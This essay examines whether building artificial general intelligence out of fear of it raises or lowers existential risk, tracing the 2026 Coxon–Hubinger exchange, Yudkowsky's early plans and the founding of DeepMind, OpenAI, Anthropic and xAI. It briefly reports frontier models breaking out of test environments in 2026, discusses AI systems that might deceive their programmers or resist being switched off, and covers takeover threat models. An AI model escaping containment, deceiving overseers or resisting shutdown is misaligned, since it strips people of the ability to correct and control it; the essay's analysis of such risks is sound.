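# Building artificial general intelligence out of fear of it: the case for, the case against, and the record

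## What is being warned against?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of the people trying to build it believe it could end humanity, and some of them say that danger is why they are building it. If AGI is coming anyway, they want careful people to make it first. Critics reply that this makes the danger worse. AI researchers have argued about this among themselves for years. In September 2026, a short exchange between two researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, brought the argument to a much larger public.

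On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public had reason to listen, because both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts.

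Evan Hubinger, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints both men's posts at length, including two qualifications from Hubinger that retellings often left out. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He also believed that Anthropic was trying its best. He wrote as an employee and announced no plan to leave.

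So two colleagues who both thought AI could kill everyone made opposite decisions about working on it. Coxon had already described what he thought kept people at Anthropic. Staff there understand the stakes, he wrote, but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a hubristic gamble. In the reply that Hindustan Times printed, Hubinger gave no reason for staying, so attributing this reasoning to him would be a guess.

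### The terms, and the fear

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, able to do work that no team of researchers can. Much of the fear concerns the step from AGI to superintelligence, because an AGI could do a good researcher's job, including AI research. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors recovered, though the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, that such a disaster might lead to extinction through war or the collapse of infrastructure.

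Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even if their intentions are bad. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier companies because they build some of them.

One reason AGI might be catastrophic even if its makers mean well is that they may fail to give it the aims they intended. Developers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They train it on data and feedback, then test it, but a system that passes every test can still behave differently in a situation nobody tested. In a chatbot this produces an odd answer, but it could be fatal in a system that plans better than its makers and has different aims, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computers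 and nobody able to switch the system off. Switching it off may also be hard, a problem Nielsen compares to turning off a large social network on which powerful interests have come to depend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the problem for longer than most, takes one of the grimmest views. Its publication *The Problem* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

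The other answer assumes that the engineering goes well. Nielsen argues that a system able to understand biology deeply enough to cure diseases could also design a virus, and that an obedient system is useful to whoever gives the orders. A careful company can train its own models to refuse, but militaries, rival firms and open-source groups may set different limits. Safeguards can also be removed cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom Nielsen cites, spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Some people would want such help. In the 1990s, leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin to try to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. On this view, a well-meaning company could succeed completely at alignment and still cause a group like that to get a superintelligence sooner.

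Plenty of informed people reject some or all of this. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the physical limits it would have to overcome. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who supports work on AI safety, complained that the classic arguments about AI accidents had influenced where millions of dollars and many careers went without getting enough scrutiny, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Hubinger's 10% is an informed person's judgement, and nobody has measured the risk or knows how to. If the sceptics are right, building AGI out of fear is misguided because the fear is mistaken. It is harder to say what follows if the fear is reasonable.

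### The warning has two parts

The warning is that people who take existential risk seriously may respond in extreme ways, such as putting their lives on hold, and that one such response, building AGI themselves, may increase the risk that frightened them.

Anna Salamon, who has spent many years among people worried about AI, set out the first part in 2022 in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*. Acquaintances had told her that they were suspending parts of normal life because AI was an emergency. Some had lost their hobbies or serious intellectual interests, and she was unhappy to see people shelve plans for love and children. She proposed considering how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it. Skipping sleep makes sense for a problem with a five-hour deadline but not for one with a one-year deadline, and she thought the period of highest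 AI risk might come in a couple of years or in more than thirty. She argued that sacrificing health and general skill to make progress can be sensible for someone who understands the problem accurately, but that anyone else should keep them because they are likelier to be useful than whatever the sacrifice would achieve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, gives similar advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, arguing that even on the shortest forecasts he has seen, people would face the consequences of debt and exhaustion before any AI catastrophe.

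Salamon acknowledges that her evidence comes from conversation and observation. It is good evidence that the pattern exists, but we can learn little from it about how common the pattern is.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gave the clearest early statement of the second part in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that someone who fears a world-ending machine can either build a safe machine first, to forestall the dangerous one, or try to stop people from building such machines at all. The worried people she knew had spent years on the first idea, even though it was extraordinarily ambitious, and had dismissed the second as unrealistic. Grace thought they were applying different standards of ambition to the two ideas. Salamon returned to the subject in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), writing more bluntly that, as far as she could tell, efforts to reduce existential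 risk from AI had backfired fairly often.

The second test in Salamon's 2022 essay also applies to building AGI, though the essay does not warn against doing so. Building a frontier system to make it safe is a large, hard-to-reverse bet on a particular approach, and Hubinger says that nobody at his company yet has a plan for its final stage. A builder can answer that people can only learn how to make such a plan by working with the most capable systems. That may be true, but it is a claim about how research works, and urgent fear is not evidence for it.

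### Three things that "misguided" can mean

Someone who calls building AGI misguided may mean that it raises the total risk. This claim about consequences compares the chance of catastrophe if the worried person builds AGI with the chance if they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer working alone would reach AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful developer, whose risk would be only 10%, then enters and has an even chance of finishing first. The total risk falls to 15%. But the two are now competing, so both hurry. If hurrying adds five percentage points to each developer's risk, the total returns to 20%. If it adds six, the total rises to 21%, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. The careful developer is still the safer of the two, so a company can be safer than its rivals and still increase the total risk.

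Nielsen believes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, because their work makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. He adds that he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

A critic may instead mean that building AGI is wrong even if it lowers the risk, because it gambles with the lives of people who never agreed to the bet. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this gamble to the first nuclear test in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. Some scientists on the atomic bomb project had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculations had allayed that fear. Saunders could accept the test on those terms, but he suspects that a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world would have been too high. Salamon's own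 rule is looser. She says we probably shouldn't let companies build something if most experts put the chance that it kills everyone above 10%. She concedes that other sound principles conflict with this rule, including distrust of governments that control technology and respect for inventions that might save billions of lives.

Hubinger's estimate is at least a hundred times Saunders's threshold, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Hubinger's figure covers all AI, whoever builds it. A company can make the replacement argument, that most of this danger would exist without it and that it should answer only for the part it adds or removes. Coxon wrote that a gamble of this kind "should not be launched from a private company’s Slack" (an office chat program). He was objecting to who decides, so his objection would stand even if the company's calculations were correct.

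The mildest version of the warning is that building AGI is a poor use of effort. The work might be permissible and lower the risk a little, but the same talent and money would have lowered it more elsewhere. Nielsen's suggested test for individuals is whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or strengthens governance and defences in the rest of society. The charge can be fair to some employees and not others, because their alternatives differ. A gifted engineer with no patience for politics, for example, has different options from a lawyer with no knowledge of computing.

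People often confuse these meanings. The computer scientist Cal Newport, responding to the September exchange, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he condemns those who continue their work while believing that they might kill everyone. He is objecting to their willingness to take that risk, and his objection isn't evidence that Anthropic has made extinction more likely.

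### Whom the warning addresses

A safety-motivated developer is a person or organisation whose stated main reason for building AGI is to make its arrival less dangerous. The definition relies on stated reasons because private motives are not on record. The warning applies differently to those who build AGI for profit, out of curiosity or to keep their country ahead. A safety-motivated developer who raises existential risk has defeated the purpose of building AGI. A firm that raises the risk while building AGI for money has done something dangerous, which is a matter for regulators, but it has not failed by its own standards.

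Companies, and often individuals, have several of these motives at once. Fortune notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than the other leading AI companies, but that it and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, compete hard with each other and want to outpace Chinese firms. Coxon distinguished between his two employers and thought many staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. Grace has met other motives among people who are worried about AI. She says that working out how minds function is deeply interesting and hard to stay out of, and that someone who expects AI to cure ageing may not want to leave that benefit to the next generation. Newport suspects a motive closer to religion, a hope of summoning a digital deity.

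Some sceptics conclude that the talk of danger is salesmanship. Coxon denied this in his announcement, and he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, which counts against the cynical reading, at least for him. Nielsen, who is critical of the companies' strategy, also calls explanations from self-interest too glib, because many people who worry about extinction have passed up fortunes. But both camps tend to overestimate how much sincerity settles, since a sincere person can be wrong about the effects of building AGI and a company that likes money can still make the field safer.

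### What would have to be true

The charge that safety-motivated developers have raised the risk holds only if three things are true. First, advanced AI must be dangerous enough for the comparison to matter. Second, these developers must have changed when powerful systems arrive, how much money and talent flow into the field, how many serious competitors there are, or how much care everyone takes. Third, the harm done by added speed and rivalry must outweigh the good done by added care. The developers' claim to have lowered the risk requires the same first two conditions, but the good must outweigh the harm.

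Both sides therefore have to be consistent about how much influence a company has. If rivals would have built the same systems at the same time, the company can't be blamed for speeding up development, but it still has to show that its presence made those systems safer. A critic who says the company greatly sped up the field but had no effect on the field's safety practices needs separate evidence for each claim.

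Some of that evidence is on record, including release dates, investments, published promises, and the times a company kept a promise to its own disadvantage or dropped one. Any claim about what competitors would have done if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed is a guess, though sometimes a well-supported one.

The moral charge depends on how much risk anyone may impose on others, whether those others had any say, and whether the builder would really stop if the danger proved too great. Better estimates of timing would not settle it. The charge of wasted effort is the easiest to support, since it requires only that the same person had something better to do. The first part of the warning, about lives on hold, is right only if the sacrifices reduce people's usefulness more than they increase it. Salamon's observations make that plausible, especially for people who are wearing themselves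 out on work that nobody has good reason to think will help.

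## How does fear of AI turn into a plan to build it?

Giving up a hobby because AI is an emergency is a long way from building AGI, but a few steps connect them, and each can sound reasonable. The reasoning runs as follows: AI could kill everyone, so the stakes outweigh everything else and ordinary goals can wait. Only a direct contribution to the problem counts, and nobody else who is making one is careful enough, so I must build AGI myself. Coxon described the last step when he wrote that staff at Anthropic believe they must do it themselves. The earlier steps are an inference from what worried people have written about their lives, and some of them, like Grace, accept the first step but never reach the last.

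### The stakes and the sacrifices

If AI could kill everyone, preventing that matters more than almost anything else, but a particular person may still be unable to do much about it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, saw people confuse the two when they kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superintelligence safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he describes a common argument that, given the stakes, even an infinitesimal chance that the institute was right would be enough reason to donate. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and he thought the institute's leading figures did too. Mowshowitz makes a related point about nuclear war. He says the risk is real but shouldn't radically change the lives of people whose actions don't affect it.

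Salamon's 2022 essay argues that whether ordinary goals can wait during an emergency depends on how long it lasts and how well anyone knows what to do. Duration matters because in a long emergency, people start to suffer from neglecting those goals before the work is finished. Knowledge matters because the sacrifice also uses up free time for reading, crafts and friendships, which makes people more capable in general. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage may be right to give up that time for long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows exactly what the money will achieve. Salamon thinks nobody has knowledge like that about AI, and her advice rests more on this than on any forecast of when AGI will arrive. For all she knows, most of the people burning themselves out would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities.

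She wants worried people to be honest enough that others can rely on their words, to keep their integrity when they are frightened, and to get practice at finishing things together, such as films, buildings or political experiments. She also lists deep scientific knowledge, engineering skill, an understanding of the wider culture, the ability to love and laugh, and time, by which she means AI and computer chips that are less advanced than they might have been. She includes skill in machine learning too, but notes that it is in some tension with wanting time. That is about as close as the essay comes to the problem of building AGI. The tension is acute for anyone building it, because they would use that skill to make AI more advanced sooner.

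Salamon says her opinion about love and children is probably the hardest to justify. She worries that people who set aside their deepest goals damage their capacity to care in general. If she is right, the sacrifice gradually weakens the concern that prompted it. That would be a particular problem for someone who wants to build AGI because he trusts his own concern for humanity.

She also thinks alarm can do people good. She has heard that a brush with death sometimes puts people in touch with what matters, and she suspects that some come to AI risk hoping for the same effect. She tells a wake-up call from a loan by looking at how the person lives. Someone who has woken up tries new things, faces minor conflicts and keeps a home that is good to live in, while someone who is borrowing lives on stimulants, has no time for textbooks and can't take an interest in anything new.

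One reader of the essay admitted finding emergencies attractive because all the moves in them are forced. In a fire, for example, there are no awkward trade-offs to weigh. "I must build it" has the same appeal, which raises the question of whether building AGI really is forced or only feels that way.

### Why it has to be me

The belief that only direct contributions count tends to push people towards working on AI systems. Salamon has watched people wear themselves out on more or less random machine-learning internships because they thought AI risk required it, and she couldn't see how the sacrifice made sense. Mowshowitz claims that people who go into AI to help will, by default, work mainly on capabilities and make things worse. He gives no figures, so this is an experienced observer's impression. But the doubt is fair, since work can be close to AGI without doing anything about its dangers.

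The next step in the reasoning is that nobody else is careful enough. This may well be true, but people are badly placed to judge it, because they know their own good intentions directly and have to guess at a rival's from press releases and rumours. Even if they are right about their rivals, their own project may not be careful enough either.

The conclusion "I must build it" also does not follow from the steps before it. Someone who thinks every existing developer is careless could do safety research that others can use, or could try to stop all of them. To reach the conclusion, the person must also believe that those alternatives would fail and that a new project would do more good than harm.

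### A builder who became afraid

The best-documented case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published his plans as he made them and later explained what had been wrong with them. He wanted to build superintelligence before he came to fear it, so his history mostly helps explain the last stage of how fear turns into a plan to build.

On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed to use open-source AI development to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010. He used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan relied on a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. That July, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's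 *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its goals fit reasonably well with what people want.

In late 2002 Yudkowsky worked out what the AI designs he had been proposing since 1997 would have done, and concluded that his project could have killed everyone. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes this realization and his efforts not to soften it. Saying that he had almost destroyed the world would have exaggerated his importance, but saying that he had no working code would have excused him too easily, because he had fully intended to write some.

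The most useful part of the essay explains why he took so long to stop. He writes that AGI researchers lost a great deal of status if they admitted they weren't ready to write code. The field had no recognised place for someone who intended to build AGI, didn't yet know how, and was trying to find out what was missing. He had also never felt that the future could really be lost. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

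He came to suspect that other researchers had a similar blind spot, and that being beaten by a rival felt more real to them than killing everyone by mistake. He thought this was why they argued that delaying for safety would only let careless projects win. He concedes that it is risky to say what other people are thinking, and admits that he used to make the same argument.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody was grading him "on a curve", meaning that even the best available project could still kill everyone, however much worse its competitors were. This objection is strong if the best project is almost certain to fail, but weaker if AGI is coming regardless and careful work substantially reduces the risk of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between builders and critics is about which of these situations they are in.

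Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that put safety first was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a part to be added to a finished machine. He thought a researcher had to stop thinking about rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required.

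The essay, like Salamon's observations, is evidence of how frightened people reason, but it is testimony rather than measurement. Yudkowsky wrote it about six years after the events, as a lesson for others, and later accounts give different dates. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that Yudkowsky realized in 2001 that a superintelligence would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making one friendly would be hard.

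### The plan that survived

Yudkowsky stopped preparing to write code but still hoped to work out how to build a Friendly AI. In 2008 he described himself as moving from an incomplete map of the problem to a complete one.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky's position was contradictory from the start. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls Yudkowsky visiting his New York company, Webmind, in 2000. Webmind was trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky wanted it to stop, or at least to think much harder about safety. On the same visit he showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing specifically to create AGI. Goertzel, who was later the institute's head of research, says Yudkowsky has swung ever since between claiming that only he can build safe AGI and warning that anyone who builds it will kill everyone.

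Goertzel is recalling events from decades ago, and he still builds AGI systems, so he has a stake in the dispute. The two claims are also compatible, because a person can believe both that AGI will be deadly unless its builders meet a very high standard and that only his own group is trying to meet it. This is how fear can support a plan to build AGI. The plan's weak point is the evidence that the group will succeed, which Karnofsky attacked in 2012.

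Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had produced an AGI and a formal argument for its Friendliness, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the system on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. The programmers might have expressed their values wrongly, or expressed them correctly and failed to see where they led. Or the AGI might have the right values but a mistaken picture of the world. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

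Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. He expected that an AGI could work as a tool, and that it might even help people solve the Friendliness problem. He argued that the institute was adding to the danger by encouraging researchers to think about agents. He also thought that anyone who rushed to launch an agent to gain power would be unlikely to slow down for Friendliness theory, and that security measures would be a better defence.

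Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, reviewed a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect in ways the institute hadn't yet answered clearly in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool has held up poorly, since companies now deliberately build agents, including the ones that broke out of their test environments in 2026. But his objection to betting everything on an untested theory doesn't depend on that expectation.

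The Singularity Institute had softened its wording by 2011, when its *Strategic Plan* gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. This left open who would create it. In October 2013 Karnofsky met the institute's leaders, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was also there. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He added that the work didn't necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement, but that it would need a project with far more concern for safety than any he could see.

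In August 2026, people who had followed MIRI for years again debated how far it had meant to build AGI itself. One critic said that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Asked for evidence, the critic cited the plan as of around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's recollection that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. The reply was that the plan started with theory, so if the theory had failed, MIRI would have had nothing to build and would have done little harm.

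The tax forms clearly show the founders' original purpose. The 2013 transcript shows that Yudkowsky still wanted someone as cautious as he was to build a Friendly AI, and had not ruled out doing it at MIRI. The evidence for 2016 is a second-hand memory. MIRI now calls for everyone, including itself, to stop.

### When the conclusion is a warning sign

Three weeks after describing his own mistake, Yudkowsky published a more general defence against mistakes of that kind in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He defines an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something even when it seems right. His example is a half-finished AI that decides it ought to deceive its programmers. The programmers would take that decision as a sign that they had made an error in the AI's goals. Yudkowsky would want the AI to shut down automatically, without rechecking its reasoning, because a faulty mind would probably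 approve its own conclusion.

He thinks people need similar rules. Someone who concludes that they should rob banks for the greater good is more likely to have gone wrong in their thinking than to be right. One reason is what Yudkowsky calls corrupted hardware. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, written the same month, suggests that evolution has shaped people to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. Another reason is that some actions go well several times and then fail disastrously because of something the person never considered.

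Yudkowsky objects that someone who allows for both problems and redoes the calculation is still using the same unreliable mind. He has also noticed that people who revise their ethics in this way always make them looser, and seldom look two or three times for an alternative first.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the rules are absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme. A watchman caught them on board but let them continue because he believed they were escaping the Gestapo, and they didn't warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn what the saboteurs did.

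Applying the injunction to AGI takes a further step, because people don't normally forbid building software as they forbid murder. An AGI project resembles the forbidden cases if it gambles with the lives of people who never agreed, or if its founders expect it to give them decisive power. A founder might answer that the company is developing a technology, as many others do, with more precautions than most. The injunction doesn't help us choose between these descriptions. It also assumes that people err in their own favour, and Yudkowsky says that creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. His assumption is plausible for AGI builders, since money, status and fascination with the work all favour going ahead. A separate argument for restraint, the unilateralist's curse, doesn't require anyone to be biased.

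Distrust of urgency can also go too far, because urgency has produced useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that MIRI was the first organised group to argue that someone should start on the problem before it became an emergency. One of its workshops, in November 2012, led to new work in mathematical logic. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser argued for technical research partly on the grounds that nobody else would make the progress. Nearly the same premise leads people to build AGI. At MIRI it led to workshops and papers, although Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. Salamon allows that people with a better plan than most have a better case for working at the expense of their long-term capacities, though she has doubts even about them. If such people are wrong about a theorem, they have wasted some years, whereas Yudkowsky later said that the risk he had been planning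 to take would have killed him and everyone else.

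## Which AI companies began from fear of AI?

Shane Legg told Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group that prioritized safety was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. Two years later, he co-founded DeepMind to build it. The founders of four later companies had also warned about AI in public, and most of them cited one of the earlier companies as a reason for starting their own.

### DeepMind and its worried investors

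Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and hoping that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

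Still, fear was probably not the main motive at DeepMind. Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, described the aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The founders also could not point to a careless rival, because hardly anyone was openly trying to build AGI in 2010.

Fear mattered more among DeepMind's funders. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who was already giving money to the Singularity Institute, and Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major funder. The institute, now MIRI, has said it regrets the introduction. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, had become alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He donated to the institute and invested early in DeepMind, hoping that worried owners could make a company more careful. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor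 that he doubted the strategy had worked. Elon Musk also bought a stake, and explained in 2014 that he liked to keep an eye on what was going on in AI.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders had reportedly asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. But the world's most ambitious AGI project now belonged to one of the world's richest companies, and at least one person who had been keeping an eye on the project was very unhappy about that.

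### OpenAI, against Google

Musk said in October 2014 that developing AI was like summoning a demon. By his own account, he had argued about it with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator (YC), wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his next post he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei, all three of whom had attended MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting.

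In May, Altman emailed Musk to say he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. Altman's email is the first in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

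That is the replacement argument, which Altman made in a few lines. He gave no reason for thinking that AI couldn't be stopped, and Musk didn't ask for one.

Altman's plan by late June was for the new group to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. In November Altman proposed bylaws that required the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on December 11, 2015.

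Musk's fear of DeepMind was mostly about who would end up in charge. In a February 2016 email, he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't complain in that email that its engineers were careless. Two months later he told an aide that he and the others had created OpenAI because AI's power had to be widely distributed and kept out of the control of any one company or person.

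Spreading a technology widely is a sensible defence against a tyrant but a poor one against accidents and terrorists, and someone pointed this out to Musk within a month of the launch. The sender, whose name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, warned that giving AI away might increase the danger and recommended *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Openness was supposed to keep any one person or group from controlling AGI, but it was provisional from the start. The founders weren't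 hiding this, since Greg Brockman, another of them, drafted a similar if vaguer answer for *Wired* that March.

OpenAI competed with DeepMind from the start. Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company succeeded. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Tom's Hardware calls DeepMind's success probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's existence, and the emails support that.

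So MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, had helped to fund the company that OpenAI's founders feared. Altman thinks Yudkowsky also helped bring about OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was disreputable, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. It suits Altman to say this about one of his fiercest critics, who had written in 2021 that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. But the drafts that Altman sent to Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time, suggest that the claim is at least partly true.

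### Anthropic, against OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and worked mainly on safety. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes at length from a 2017 podcast interview in which he worried about an arms race where companies hurried to be first and neglected safety. At the time, he thought the answer was cooperation. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined for OpenAI's executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and how to win.

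This is Hedley's memory of a meeting some nine years earlier, and Brockman may remember it differently. But Anthropic's founders seem to have drawn the same lesson from several similar episodes. Seven OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, left and started the company in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman also had personal conflicts. Amodei gave a milder account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to take some people you trust and carry out your own.

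OpenAI's founders had judged DeepMind largely from outside, through interviews, rumours and Musk's quarrel with Page. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI for years, so their distrust of the company was better informed, though office politics had also had more time to influence their judgment.

Anthropic has since said that it hopes to create a race to the top, in which one careful and successful company pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that building AI carefully could be commercially successful, and to get companies to compete on safety. The plan therefore requires Anthropic to succeed in the market that worried its founders. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz, whom Altman had once tentatively chosen for OpenAI's five-person board, also invested. The same small group of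 rich people worried about AI had been asked at least twice to back a safer alternative.

### xAI, against OpenAI and Google

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on every laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out.

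Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. In an interview that spring, he had accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct, which he regarded as teaching them to lie, and complained again that Larry Page didn't take safety seriously. He proposed building an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe.

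This is a thin theory of alignment. People cage many animals that they find interesting, and Musk did not explain how a developer could make curiosity an AI's main motive. But the reasoning behind the company was familiar. Hagy (2023), reporting on the launch for Fortune, observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not do so.

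Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the two together at about $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. SpaceX later renamed the AI business SpaceXAI.

### Safe Superintelligence, against distraction

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI longer than Amodei or Musk. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, which they said could lead to human extinction. That November, as a board member, he helped fire Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* highlights a *New Yorker* report that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of office chat messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running the company. Most of the staff threatened to leave, the board brought Altman back within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part.

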